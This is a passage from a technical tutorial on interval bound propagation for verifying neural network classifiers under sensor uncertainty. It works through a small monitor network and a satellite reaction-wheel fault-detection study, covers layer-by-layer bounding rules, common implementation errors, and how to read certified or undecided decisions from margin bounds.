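A Fourier transform separates a signal into frequencies, each with a real and an imaginary part. Interval arithmetic bounds both parts exactly because each is a weighted sum that uses every reading once. It gives too wide an interval for the amplitude, √(real² + imaginary²), because the two parts depend on the same readings. *Interval propagation through the discrete Fourier transform* (De Angelis, Behrendt and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that finds the exact limits of the amplitude, and tests it on a signal of 128 readings, each ± 2. The algorithm adds one reading at a time and keeps only the outermost of the possible points, which are enough to determine those limits. Checking every combination of interval endpoints was practical only for very short signals.

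Even exact intervals for each feature can form a box that is too large, as with the two histogram bins. Bounding the preprocessing and the network in one calculation can avoid some of this excess by tracking the readings that features share. For a speech classifier, Ryou and colleagues reduced the preprocessing to a matrix multiplication, a squaring step, another matrix multiplication and a logarithm, then carried guaranteed bounds from the audio samples to the predicted word. *Parametric Electromagnetic Information* (2026) also covers a complete chain, from a physical model to a neural decoder. Only one quantity, an angle, varies in that chain, so its range could be split into 100,000 short intervals.

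### The satellite reaction-wheel study

Other pipelines are too complicated for such a calculation. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) examines one from researchers at Thales and KTH Royal Institute of Technology that detects faults in reaction wheels, the motor-driven flywheels that turn a satellite. The paper verifies the pipeline's neural networks and uses sampling for the rest.

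The input is a series of spin rates and friction torques. In *Physics-Informed Detection of Friction Anomalies in Satellite Reaction Wheels*, Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello and colleagues (2025) estimate the torque from the motor current and the difference between the spin rates just before and just after each measurement. An error in one spin rate therefore affects several values in the series.

The software then processes a few hours of data in three steps:

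1. It fits a friction model to a short moving window and marks a change wherever the fit gets worse.
2. It estimates the friction in each segment between changes.
3. It sorts the jumps in friction from one segment to the next into two histograms. Increases that a similar decrease soon reverses go into the histogram for anomaly C, and the remaining jumps go into the one for anomaly D.

A separate network classifies each histogram as showing no anomaly or an anomaly of urgency 1, 2 or 3. Both networks have a single hidden layer of 10 ReLU neurons. Simple thresholds handle two other anomalies, A and B. On validation data, the system detected every C and D anomaly, although it rated 19% of the urgency-2 D cases as urgency 3.

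Longuet and colleagues wanted to know whether these classifications would stay the same despite errors in the sensor series. They did not verify the whole pipeline because they knew of no formal analysis tool suited to the complex Python calculations in the preprocessing, and because their verification program, Marabou, requires an interval for every network input. They therefore perturbed each series 10 times, computed the 10 histograms, and took the lowest and highest value in each bin. They call the resulting box an envelope. For perturbations without a random element, they varied the strength instead, for example from half the chosen strength to full strength.

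Marabou then searched the envelope for a histogram that the network would put in a different class. For networks this small, it always either finds one or proves that none exists. In one case, with noise at 0.5% of the signal's amplitude, the envelope of an urgency-1 C anomaly contained a histogram that the network classified as urgency 2.

The researchers measured how often they could prove that the class stayed the same throughout the envelope, using series that the system had classified correctly:

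| Perturbation | Effect on the series | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Random errors within fixed limits | Much less harmful than the other two kinds of noise at similar signal-to-noise ratios |
| Gaussian noise | Normally distributed errors | More harmful than uniform noise, and more likely to hide an anomaly |
| Poisson noise | Errors from a Poisson distribution | The most harmful noise; at high strengths, the networks could miss up to 100% of anomalies |
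| Linear trend | A steadily growing bias | Little change |
| Missing data | Random loss of 0.1% to 50% of the measurements | Little change for most classes |
| Amplitude scaling | Every value changes by the same percentage | Strong effect above 2% |

Amplitude scaling resembles a calibration error that makes a sensor read, say, 3% too high at every value. Most of the resulting classification errors concerned urgency, and the networks were quite robust at detecting whether an anomaly was present. This is probably because the histograms for different urgency levels of anomaly C peak in different places, and scaling the friction data moves those peaks. The remaining errors were more often missed anomalies than false alarms, and missed anomalies are more dangerous for a satellite.

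These results cover the network's behavior over the envelope, but they do not amount to a proof about the whole pipeline from sensor data to class. As Longuet and colleagues acknowledge, the envelope is neither an over-approximation, which would contain every histogram that the perturbation could produce, nor an under-approximation, which would contain only such histograms. Ten samples can miss possible histograms, while the box around them includes combinations of bin values that no perturbed series would produce. So even when Marabou proves that the class never changes inside the envelope, a perturbed series may produce a histogram outside it and get a different class. A counterexample is also inconclusive, because it may be a histogram that could never occur.

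The researchers cite experimental results to defend the envelope as a good approximation. Increasing the number of perturbed series from 10 to 100 widened it by only about 2% and took roughly nine times as much computation. If the bin values were normally distributed, the envelope would have widened by about 63%. The small increase suggests that ordinary random noise produces few histograms far outside the envelope.

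It is much less informative about the worst case, because independent random errors mostly cancel and a shared calibration error does not. Sampling can instead support a statement about probability. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) covers one such method, scenario optimisation, which fits a small set around random samples and limits the probability that a new sample falls outside it. Ten samples are too few for a strong statement, because an eleventh random series has up to a 2 in 11 chance of setting a new minimum or maximum in any given bin.

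Longuet and colleagues also looked for conditions on the histogram that would guarantee a class regardless of the perturbation. They combined limits on each bin, on weighted sums and, for one class, on local averages. Using Marabou, they proved that every histogram meeting the conditions for "no C", C1 or C3 is assigned that class, but they found no adequate conditions for C2 or any class of anomaly D. Applying these proofs to uncertain sensor data would still require sound bounds on the histogram.

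## Propagating the intervals through the network, layer by layer

After preprocessing, the monitor's two inputs are x1 = 1.0 ± 0.2 for temperature and x2 = 0.5 ± 0.1 for pressure. Its network first computes two hidden values,

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2),

and then three logits,

zA = h1 + h2, zB = h1 − h2 and zC = 2·h2 + 0.5.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for each of these values, one layer at a time. Its usual form comes from Gowal and colleagues and has hardly changed since 2018. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gives the same formulas and describes IBP as the core of all recent leading methods for training networks with provable bounds.

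### Affine layers

An affine layer computes z = Wx + b, where W is a table of weights with one row per neuron and b is a list of constants. To find the range of neuron i, write each input as x_j = μ_j + d_j. Here μ_j is the midpoint of the input's interval, and d_j is the deviation from it, which can be anything from −r_j to r_j. The neuron's output is then

z_i = Σ_j W_ij·μ_j + b_i + Σ_j W_ij·d_j.

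Only the last sum varies. It is largest when d_j = r_j for every positive weight and d_j = −r_j for every negative one, because each term then equals |W_ij|·r_j. The opposite choices give the smallest sum, which is the same number with a minus sign. The new midpoint μ′ and half-width r′ are therefore

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the table of weights with all the minus signs removed. The constants b shift the interval without widening it, so they appear only in the first formula.

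For x1 − x2, the weights are 1 and −1. The midpoint is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the half-width is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Without the absolute values, the half-width would be 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, which would be right only if the two errors always rose and fell together.

Omae and colleagues used an equivalent rule in 1991 that works directly with the limits, swapping an input's limits wherever its weight is negative.

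Either rule gives the exact range of a single neuron if its inputs can vary independently. The box formed by several neurons' intervals may still be too large, because different neurons can reach their limits at different inputs.

### Activation functions

For ReLU and other activation functions that never decrease, the program goes back to the two limits and applies the function to each, because these functions don't generally map the midpoint of the input interval to the midpoint of the output interval. For example, ReLU turns [−1, 3], with midpoint 1, into [0, 3], with midpoint 1.5.

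A ReLU is unstable if its input interval contains zero, since it may then be on for some inputs in the box and off for others. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives a small network with an unstable ReLU, y = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2), where both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. The sum lies in [−2, 2], and the ReLU narrows this to [0, 2]. Subtracting that from 2 gives [0, 2] again, which proves that y is never negative.

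Some activation functions both fall and rise. One is GELU, which is common in transformers and multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. According to *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023), it has a minimum of about −0.17 near x = −0.75. GELU falls to the left of this point and rises to the right, so its upper limit over an interval is the larger of its values at the two ends. Its lower limit is the minimum if the interval contains the turning point, and otherwise the smaller of the two end values.

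Suppose the input lies in [−2, −0.5]. GELU is about −0.046 at −2 and −0.154 at −0.5, but it reaches its minimum of about −0.170 between them. The output interval is therefore [−0.170, −0.046], whereas using only the endpoints would give [−0.154, −0.046].

The stored minimum must not be above the function's true minimum, even by a rounding error. Many programs compute GELU with an approximate formula whose minimum is about −0.17004, so a stored value of −0.17 would be slightly too high. A value of −0.1701 is low enough for both the exact and approximate formulas.

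*Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (2021) gives a rule for functions that fall to a minimum, rise to a maximum and then fall again, where any of these stages may be missing. The rule is to evaluate the function at both ends of the interval and at any turning point inside it. It also covers SiLU, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which has a minimum of about −0.278 at x = −1.2785.

### The monitor's forward pass

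For a network with only affine layers and increasing activation functions, the whole algorithm is:

```
function propagate(lower, upper):
    for each layer, in order:
        if the layer is affine, with weights W and constants b:
            mid   = (lower + upper) / 2
            half  = (upper - lower) / 2
            mid2  = W * mid + b
            half2 = abs(W) * half
            lower = mid2 - half2
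            upper = mid2 + half2
        if the layer is an increasing activation f:
            lower = f(lower)
            upper = f(upper)
    return lower, upper
```

For the monitor, the first affine layer gives

- x1 + x2: midpoint 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 and half-width 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so [1.2, 1.8]
- x1 − x2: midpoint 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and half-width 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so [0.2, 0.8].

Both intervals are entirely positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and h1 lies in [1.2, 1.8] and h2 in [0.2, 0.8]. The second affine layer gives

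- zA: midpoint 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 and half-width 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6
- zB: midpoint 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 and half-width 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6
- zC: midpoint 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 and half-width 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

This network is small enough to find the exact ranges by hand. Since neither ReLU changes its input anywhere in the box, we can substitute the formulas for h1 and h2 into the logits:

zA = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1

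zB = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2

zC = 2·(x1 − x2) + 0.5.

Each input now appears only once in each formula, so interval arithmetic gives the exact ranges.

| Logit | Value at the midpoint | Interval from IBP | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|
| zA | 2.0 | [1.4, 2.6] | [1.6, 2.4] |
| zB | 1.0 | [0.4, 1.6] | [0.8, 1.2] |
| zC | 1.5 | [0.9, 2.1] | [0.9, 2.1] |

All three computed intervals are sound, because each contains the exact range. The interval for zC is exact because zC depends only on h2. The interval for zB is three times as wide as the exact range, and the one for zA is 1.5 times as wide. zA cannot reach 2.6, because h1 would have to be 1.8 while h2 was 0.8, and h1 reaches 1.8 only if x2 = 0.6, whereas h2 reaches 0.8 only if x2 = 0.4.

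The intervals for A and C overlap, but this doesn't show that C can exceed A. Margins computed directly from h1 and h2 give a better comparison.

### Why the result is sound

For larger networks, we usually can't check the intervals against exact ranges, so we need a general proof. The claim is that for every input in the box, the network's true values at each layer lie within the intervals computed for that layer. The proof is by induction:

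1. At the input, the claim is true by definition, because the intervals are the sides of the box.
2. Suppose it is true for one layer. The rule for the next layer gives intervals that contain its output for every combination of values within the current intervals. The true values are one such combination, so the next layer's true output lies within its intervals too.
3. The claim therefore holds for every layer in turn, including the logits.

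For example, suppose the true temperature is 61 °C and the true pressure is 109 kPa. Then x1 = 1.1 and x2 = 0.45, so h1 = 1.55 and h2 = 0.65. Both are within their intervals, as are the logits, which are 2.2, 0.9 and 1.8.

Step 2 requires only that each layer's rule gives intervals wide enough to contain every output the layer can produce from its input intervals. An engineer can therefore add a new type of layer by proving this for its rule, without revisiting the rest of the network. The same argument works for networks with branches if the program computes each operation after the ones that supply its inputs.

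*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The paper states a soundness condition for each operation, and the result for the whole network follows by induction over the order of the operations. The proof covers exact arithmetic, so rounding errors need separate treatment.

### What it costs

An ordinary forward pass multiplies each layer's weights by one list of numbers. IBP does this twice, once with W and the midpoints and once with |W| and the half-widths, so it takes about twice as much computation. For the monitor, that is 20 multiplications instead of 10. The amount of computation doesn't depend on how wide the intervals are. Running the network at every corner of the input box instead would take over a million passes for 20 sensors.

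The algorithm could also keep the limits throughout and never compute a midpoint. Standard matrix software would then split W into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻, and compute

lower′ = W⁺·lower + W⁻·upper + b

upper′ = W⁺·upper + W⁻·lower + b.

Computing the limits directly with W⁺ and W⁻ takes four matrix multiplications, while the midpoint form takes two. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that is four million multiplications instead of two million. Converting between limits and midpoints takes only a few thousand operations, so it is worth doing at every affine layer. A program could avoid the extra work by checking each weight's sign, since every weight is zero in either W⁺ or W⁻, but standard matrix routines multiply by the zeros too.

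IBP needs little computation, but its bounds are loose. George and colleagues tested their Lean programs on 30 verification problems for a network that recognises handwritten digits. IBP took 6 seconds and proved none of the properties, while a version of CROWN took 23 seconds and proved six.

### Convolution, batch normalisation, pooling and residual connections

A convolution slides a small set of weights, called a kernel, along a signal or across an image. Like the linear filters used in preprocessing, it outputs weighted sums, so the affine rule applies. The program runs the convolution on the midpoints as usual, then runs it on the half-widths with the absolute values of the kernel weights and no added constant. Zeros added at the edges of the signal are exact, so their half-width is 0.

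Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values to keep them in a convenient range. During training, it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of examples. At inference, when the trained network is in use, it instead applies fixed running averages from training, as *CNN-Cert* (2018) explains. The layer then computes

y = s·(x − m) + β,

where m is the stored mean, β is a learned constant and s is a learned scale divided by the stored standard deviation. This is affine, so the half-width is multiplied by |s|.

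*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) points out that batch normalisation makes the intervals wider when the standard deviation is below 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a learned scale of 1, for example, the half-width doubles. The bounds are no less accurate, because the true outputs spread out by the same factor. Many programs merge batch normalisation into the preceding affine layer to save time, which doesn't change the intervals.

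Pooling combines neighbouring values into one. Average pooling is affine, with positive weights, so the new lower limit is the average of the old lower limits, and likewise for the upper limit. Max pooling never decreases when one of its inputs increases, so its new limits are the largest lower limit and the largest upper limit. For inputs in [1, 4] and [2, 3], it gives [2, 4].

*SHIELD* (2025) recommends average pooling for interval calculations because it often gives tighter bounds, but max pooling gives tighter bounds for some inputs. For the input intervals [0, 1.0] and [5.0, 5.1], max pooling gives an interval of width 0.1, while average pooling gives one of width 0.55. The first input is much more uncertain, but it is always smaller than the second, so it doesn't affect the maximum.

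A residual connection adds a block's input x to the block's output F(x). The program keeps the intervals for x until the block is finished, then adds the lower limits of x to those of F(x) and does the same with the upper limits. This is sound, but the dependency problem can make the resulting intervals too wide, because F(x) is computed from x.

### Products and attention

In all the layers so far, the weights are exact numbers, but some networks also multiply two values that both depend on the input. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) needed a rule for this when they extended IBP to language models in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. The smallest and largest products of two intervals always occur at their endpoints, so it is enough to multiply each endpoint of one interval by each endpoint of the other and take the smallest and largest of the four results. For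 [−1, 1] × [−3, −2], an example from *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, the products are 3, 2, −3 and −2, which gives [−3, 3].

Finding the minimum and maximum of every group of four products is awkward with standard matrix software. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) instead bounds the product of two uncertain matrices using their midpoints and half-widths. Suppose one factor is a ± r and the other is c ± t. Expanding (a + d)(c + e), where d and e are the deviations, shows that the product differs from a·c by at most

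|a|·t + r·|c| + r·t.

The same formula works for whole matrices, using only matrix multiplication and addition, but it can give a wider interval than the four-product rule. For [1, 3] × [4, 6], the formula gives 10 ± 8, or [2, 18], while the exact range is [4, 18].

Attention, the central operation in transformers, uses products of uncertain values twice. Suppose a transformer classifies a record of sensor readings taken at successive times. For each time, affine layers compute three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Attention then works as follows:

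1. For each pair of times, it computes a score by multiplying the query from one by the key from the other, number by number, and adding up the products.
2. For each query, softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1.
3. The output for that query is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

The product rule covers step 1. For step 2, Jia and colleagues find the upper limit of each weight by setting its score to the score's upper limit and all the other scores to their lower limits. They do the reverse to find the lower limit. With two scores that each lie in [0, 1], both weights lie between 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.269 and e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.731. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that these are the tightest limits on a weight if the scores vary independently, and gets tighter limits by tracking the differences between scores.

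Step 3 can lose much more precision. Suppose the two values are exactly 10 and 12. Multiplying each by its weight's interval and adding gives [5.92, 16.08]. But the weights sum to 1, so the output is always a weighted average of 10 and 12, and its exact range is [10.54, 11.46]. The interval calculation gives a wider range because it includes impossible cases where both weights are 0.269 or both are 0.731.

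Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, avoid this loss by treating steps 2 and 3 as a single operation. They prove that for fixed values, the smallest output occurs with every score at one of its limits. When the values are sorted from smallest to largest, the scores up to some point in the list are at their upper limits and the rest are at their lower limits, so K values leave only K + 1 cases to check instead of 2ᴷ. In the example, the minimum of 10.54 occurs when the score for 10 is 1 and the score for 12 is 0.

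Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added this method to a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on a small attention network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. When each pixel could change by 0.03, the share of correctly classified images whose class provably stayed the same rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. They also prove that no method can get a tighter bound from the score intervals and fixed values alone, so further improvement requires information about how the scores depend on each other or on the values.

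### Common implementation errors

Forgetting the absolute values in |W| is an easy mistake and can be hard to notice. In the monitor, it gives [1.6, 2.4] for zA and [0.8, 1.2] for zB, which happen to be the exact ranges. But it gives [1.3, 1.7] for zC, whose exact range is [0.9, 2.1]. At 62 °C and 108 kPa, zC is 2.1, which is outside the computed interval.

A program that works with lower and upper limits makes the equivalent mistake if it doesn't swap them for negative weights. For x1 − x2, it would compute 0.8 − 0.4 and 1.2 − 0.6, giving [0.4, 0.6] instead of [0.2, 0.8]. Checking that every lower limit is below its upper limit would catch some cases of this error, but not this one.

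Leaving batch normalisation in training mode is more damaging. Suppose a program sends the lower and upper limits through the network together, as a batch of two examples. For each neuron, the batch mean is the interval's midpoint and the standard deviation is its half-width. Normalisation therefore turns almost every interval into [−1, 1] before the learned scale and constant are applied, so the result no longer depends on the sensors' accuracy.

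*SHIELD* deliberately calculates the mean and variance from both sets of limits in its own interval networks. Doing this to a finished classifier would bound a different function from the one in use. Mao and colleagues describe taking the statistics from unperturbed inputs as best practice. They also found several faulty uses of batch normalisation in published training code, which they say readers could find only by studying the code carefully. George and colleagues list confusion between training and inference modes among the common bugs that let a program run normally but change what it proves.

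Hidden-layer intervals that are too narrow can lead to false proofs even if the rest of the program is correct. *SoundnessBench* (2024) presents a set of test problems for verification software and tests whether they expose this error when it is deliberately added to two leading verifiers.

Two simple tests catch many of these mistakes. The first sets every half-width to 0 and checks that both limits of each logit match the network's ordinary output. This exposes the batch normalisation error but not a missing absolute value, which has no effect on a half-width of 0. The second runs the ordinary network on many points from the box, including some corners, and checks that every neuron's value stays within its interval. A value outside its interval by more than rounding error could explain proves that the program has a bug.

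## Reading a classification decision from the output intervals

For the monitor, interval bound propagation gives logit intervals of [1.4, 2.6] for A, [0.4, 1.6] for B and [0.9, 2.1] for C. To check whether the network predicts A everywhere in the input box, as it does at the exact readings, a program has to compare the logits, and some comparisons can prove more than others.

### Comparing the logit intervals

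The simplest test is whether one logit's lower limit is above the upper limits of all the others. If it is, that logit's class wins even when its logit is as low as possible and the others are as high as possible. We can call this the logit rule.

The monitor fails the test because A's lower limit of 1.4 is below the upper limits of B (1.6) and C (2.1). The logit rule can also exclude a single class if that class's upper limit is below another class's lower limit. It excludes nothing here because the highest lower limit is A's 1.4, and the upper limits of B and C are both above it.

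The rule is this cautious because it compares A's worst case with C's best case, even if no single input produces both. In the monitor, A's logit is lowest at 58 °C and C's is highest at 62 °C. Exact logit ranges wouldn't solve the problem, since [1.6, 2.4] for A and [0.9, 2.1] for C still overlap.

### Comparing margins

A better test bounds each margin directly from the last hidden layer. The program subtracts one logit's formula from the other's before it does any interval arithmetic:

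A over B: (h1 + h2) − (h1 − h2) = 2·h2

A over C: (h1 + h2) − (2·h2 + 0.5) = h1 − h2 − 0.5.

With h1 in [1.2, 1.8] and h2 in [0.2, 0.8], this gives much narrower margins than subtracting the logit intervals:

| Margin | From the logit intervals | From h1 and h2 | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | [−0.2, 2.2] | [0.4, 1.6] | [0.4, 1.6] |
| A over C | [−0.7, 1.7] | [−0.1, 1.1] | [0.3, 0.7] |

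The margin rule excludes B because A's margin over B is always at least 0.4. It doesn't exclude C, because A's margin over C might be as low as −0.1. Gowal and colleagues call the technique "eliding the last layer" because the program merges that layer into the comparison without computing intervals for the logits.

The margin rule is never looser than the logit rule. Suppose a hidden neuron has half-width r, and its weights in the two logits are a and b. Subtracting the logit intervals adds their half-widths, so the neuron contributes (|a| + |b|)·r to the half-width of the margin. If the weights are subtracted first, the neuron contributes |a − b|·r, which is never larger than (|a| + |b|)·r. The midpoint is the same either way. In the comparison of A with B, h1 has a weight of 1 in both logits, so its contribution falls from 0.6 to 0.

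Decision theorists use the same two rules to choose between options with uncertain payoffs. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, calls them interval dominance and maximality, and illustrates them with bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. Another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. Their expected payoffs lie in [1.12, 2.80] and [0.93, 2.78], which overlap almost completely, but the first bet has the higher expected payoff at every probability in the range.

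The margin rule takes more computation when there are many classes. By Troffaes's count, comparing n options means computing 2n limits with interval dominance and n² − n with maximality. For 1,000 classes, that is 2,000 limits against 999,000. Troffaes suggests applying interval dominance first to discard some options, since it never discards one that maximality would keep. Certifying only the class predicted at the sensor readings requires just n − 1 margins.

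No other way of comparing the margin bounds would improve the result, although tighter bounds could. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that a class is the unique winner throughout the box if and only if the exact lower limits of all its margins are above zero. A limit of exactly zero allows a tie, and the predicted class then depends on how the software breaks ties.

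### The candidate set

The candidate set contains every class the bounds do not exclude. For the monitor, it is {A, C} under the margin rule and {A, B, C} under the logit rule. If the input box contains the true temperature and pressure, the candidate set contains the class the network would predict for them. If the box is only a 95% coverage region, the candidate set contains that class with at least 95% probability.

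The set can include a class that the network never predicts for any input in the box. Suppose an input x lies in [−1, 1] and the three logits are x, −x and −0.1. The larger of x and −x is never below 0, so the network never predicts the third class. But the third logit is larger than the first when x is below −0.1, and larger than the second when x is above 0.1, so neither of those classes excludes the third. This happens even with exact margins because the rule compares classes only in pairs.

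### Intervals for the class probabilities

Many users see softmax probabilities instead of logits, and these can have intervals too. A's probability is

pA = 1 / (1 + e^(zB − zA) + e^(zC − zA)),

which increases with both of A's margins. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, therefore get its lower limit by setting every margin to its lower limit, and its upper limit by setting every margin to its upper limit. They note that subtracting logit limits always gives valid margins for this formula, but that tighter ones may be available. With the margins computed from h1 and h2, the limits are

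lowest: 1 / (1 + e^−0.4 + e^0.1) ≈ 0.36

highest: 1 / (1 + e^−1.6 + e^−1.1) ≈ 0.65.

The margins from the logit intervals give [0.24, 0.77]. The exact range is about [0.46, 0.56], so even the better interval is about five times as wide as the exact range.

The range from 36% to 65% describes the network's score for state A, not the probability that the equipment is in that state. A network can give a high score to a wrong answer, and an interval around an overconfident score is just as misleading as the score itself. ReLU networks are provably overconfident far from their training data (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020, *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*).

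Bitterwolf and colleagues instead use the upper limit to prove that a network is not confident. They trained a classifier for ten kinds of object, then tested it on an image of a chimpanzee, which was not one of the ten. For every image within 0.01 of the original at each pixel, they proved that no class had a score above 22.7%, where 10% would mean complete uncertainty. A system could use a low score like this to call for a human or switch to a safe state.

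Some published formulas for probability intervals are not sound bounds. *CreINNs* (Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues, 2024) describes networks with interval weights that can also take interval inputs. Its "Interval SoftMax" varies one logit between its limits while holding the others at their midpoints. If three logits can each range from 0 to 2, it gives the first class a lower limit of 1/(1 + 2e) ≈ 0.16. But if the logits are 0, 2 and 2, the first class's probability is only 0.06. The paper's proof that the interval contains the probability covers only the case where the other logits are at their midpoints.

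To choose a single class, Wang and colleagues take a point the same fraction of the way up each probability interval, choosing the fraction that makes the resulting probabilities sum to 1. The monitor's sound intervals are [0.36, 0.65] for A, [0.09, 0.33] for B and [0.17, 0.48] for C. Here the fraction is about 45%, which gives probabilities of 0.49 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.31 for C. This is a reasonable way to choose a class, but it doesn't rule out C.

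### Certified, ambiguous or undecided

There are three possible outcomes for an input box:

- **Certified decision:** sound bounds prove that one class wins everywhere in the box.
- **Real ambiguity:** someone has found a specific point in the box where the network predicts a different class.
- **Undecided:** the bounds don't prove a winner, and nobody has found such a point.

The yearly competition for neural network verification programs scores results in much the same way. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing for an "unknown" or a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. When programs disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply an input that demonstrated it. The organisers ran the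 network on that input and ignored the program's reported output.

With plain IBP, the monitor's reading is undecided. The bound of −0.1 on A's margin over C requires h1 = 1.2 and h2 = 0.8, but h1 is 1.2 only at 58 °C and h2 is 0.8 only at 62 °C. No temperature and pressure produce both values, so this combination is not a counterexample. The margin's exact range is [0.3, 0.7], so no counterexample exists.

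Mao and colleagues give a similar example with a network that has two inputs, each in [−1, 1]. Certifying class 1 requires proving that the margin of class 2 over class 1 stays below zero. The true maximum of this margin is −0.3, so class 1 always wins, but IBP gives an upper limit of 0.6. Overlapping output intervals, or a margin interval that contains zero, show only that the calculation failed to prove a winner.

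The classification would be truly ambiguous if the pressure gauge were accurate only to ± 6 kPa. The box would then include the point at 60 °C and 104 kPa, where the logits are 2.0 for A, 0.4 for B and 2.1 for C. The network predicts C there and A at 110 kPa, and both pressures are consistent with the reading. More precise interval arithmetic could not certify A, because the uncertainty comes from the gauge.

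A program can look for such a point by testing random inputs, or by starting from one input and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the winning margin. Finding one proves that the classification can change within the input intervals, but a failed search doesn't rule this out. Gowal and colleagues show this with a handwritten eight whose pixels could each change by up to 0.1. A search with 200 steps and 10 random restarts found only images that the network still classified as an eight, but an exhaustive search found one that it classified as a two.

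### What to do with an undecided reading

When plain IBP leaves a classification undecided, the easiest remedy is often to use a tighter method, which takes more computation but can decide many of these cases. If the result is still undecided, or if the predicted class really does vary within the input intervals, the engineer has several options.

One way to resolve an undecided classification is to measure again with a second gauge. If the first gauge reads 110 ± 2 kPa and the second reads 112 ± 2 kPa, the true pressure must be between 110 and 112 kPa. This narrower interval raises the lower limit of A's margin over C from −0.1 to 0.1, so A becomes a certified decision.

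Another option is to defer to a person or a slower test. Drago and Ridella (1999), in *Possibility and Necessity Pattern Classification using an Interval Arithmetic Perceptron*, trained a network to divide its inputs into a region of certainty for each of two classes and a region where it should return "uncertain". The uncertain region covers inputs that are missing from the training data or about equally likely to belong to either class, so the method would have to be combined with a test for measurement error.

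Deferring cases is useful only if the classifier is more likely to be wrong on them than on the rest. Wang and colleagues tested this on photographs and chest X-rays, using intervals to represent uncertain noise and brightness. Accuracy on the remaining images rose as their system rejected more of the uncertain ones. This supports using interval outputs to decide which cases to defer, but it is an average result and guarantees nothing about any particular image.

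The monitor could also report {A, C} and leave the choice to whatever uses the result. That choice is unnecessary if A and C require the same action. In the satellite reaction-wheel study, for example, an operator who only needs to know whether there is an anomaly could act on a set containing urgency 1 and urgency 2.

If the system must choose one class, it needs a rule for choosing among the candidates. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) discusses rules such as maximin, which picks the action with the best worst case, and minimum regret, which picks the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best action is smallest. Suppose C is a dangerous fault, an unnecessary inspection costs €1,000 and a missed fault costs €50,000. If the candidates are {A, C}, both rules select an inspection. Neither uses the probability of C, so both would select an inspection even if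 C were extremely rare. Troffaes also notes that maximin usually selects a single option even in complete ignorance, so getting one answer from it is not evidence that the answer is right.

### Guard bands

Metrologists face a similar problem when they check whether a product meets a specification. JCGM's guidance on conformity assessment covers measured values close to a legal or technical limit. If the whole coverage interval lies on the permitted side, the product conforms with at least the stated probability. If the interval crosses the limit, metrologists need to know the distribution of the possible values to decide whether the product conforms.

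The guidance describes three decision rules that an engineer could adapt for a classifier:

| Rule | When to accept the product | Equivalent for a fault detector |
|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | The measured value is within the limit | Use the class predicted at the sensor readings |
| Guarded acceptance | The measured value is within the limit by a set amount | Report "no fault" only if the bounds exclude every fault |
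| Guarded rejection | The measured value does not exceed the limit by more than a set amount | Report a fault only if the bounds exclude "no fault" |

With simple acceptance, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50% when the measured value is very close to the limit. The set amount in the other two rules is called a guard band. For guarded acceptance, JCGM describes a guard band of two standard uncertainties as a common choice, which keeps the probability of accepting a bad product to 2.3% or less if the errors are normally distributed.

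Guarded rejection suits cases where a false accusation would do serious harm. JCGM's example is testing for nandrolone, a steroid that is banned as a growth promoter in farm animals but occurs naturally in some of them. The threshold is 2.00 µg/L, but the laboratory treats a sample as suspect only if it measures 2.37 µg/L or more, so that the true concentration is above the threshold with at least 95% probability. A suspect sample then goes to a confirmation test.

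The monitor's choice between A and C also has a guard band. Where both hidden neurons are on, A's margin over C is 2·x2 − 0.5, which is positive when the pressure is above 105 kPa. With a gauge accurate to ± 2 kPa, A certainly beats C if the reading is above 107 kPa, and C certainly beats A if it is below 103 kPa. Readings in between are ambiguous. The actual reading of 110 kPa is 3 kPa above this band, so A certainly beats C, although plain IBP does not show this.

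Most networks have no such simple boundary, because the limit for one feature depends on all the others. Bounding the margins serves the same purpose without requiring the boundary to be found. Which margins matter then depends on which errors are worse. If missing C is worse, the monitor should report A only when the bounds exclude C, and otherwise act as if C were present. If a false alarm is worse, it should raise the alarm only when C is certified.

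### The largest tolerable error

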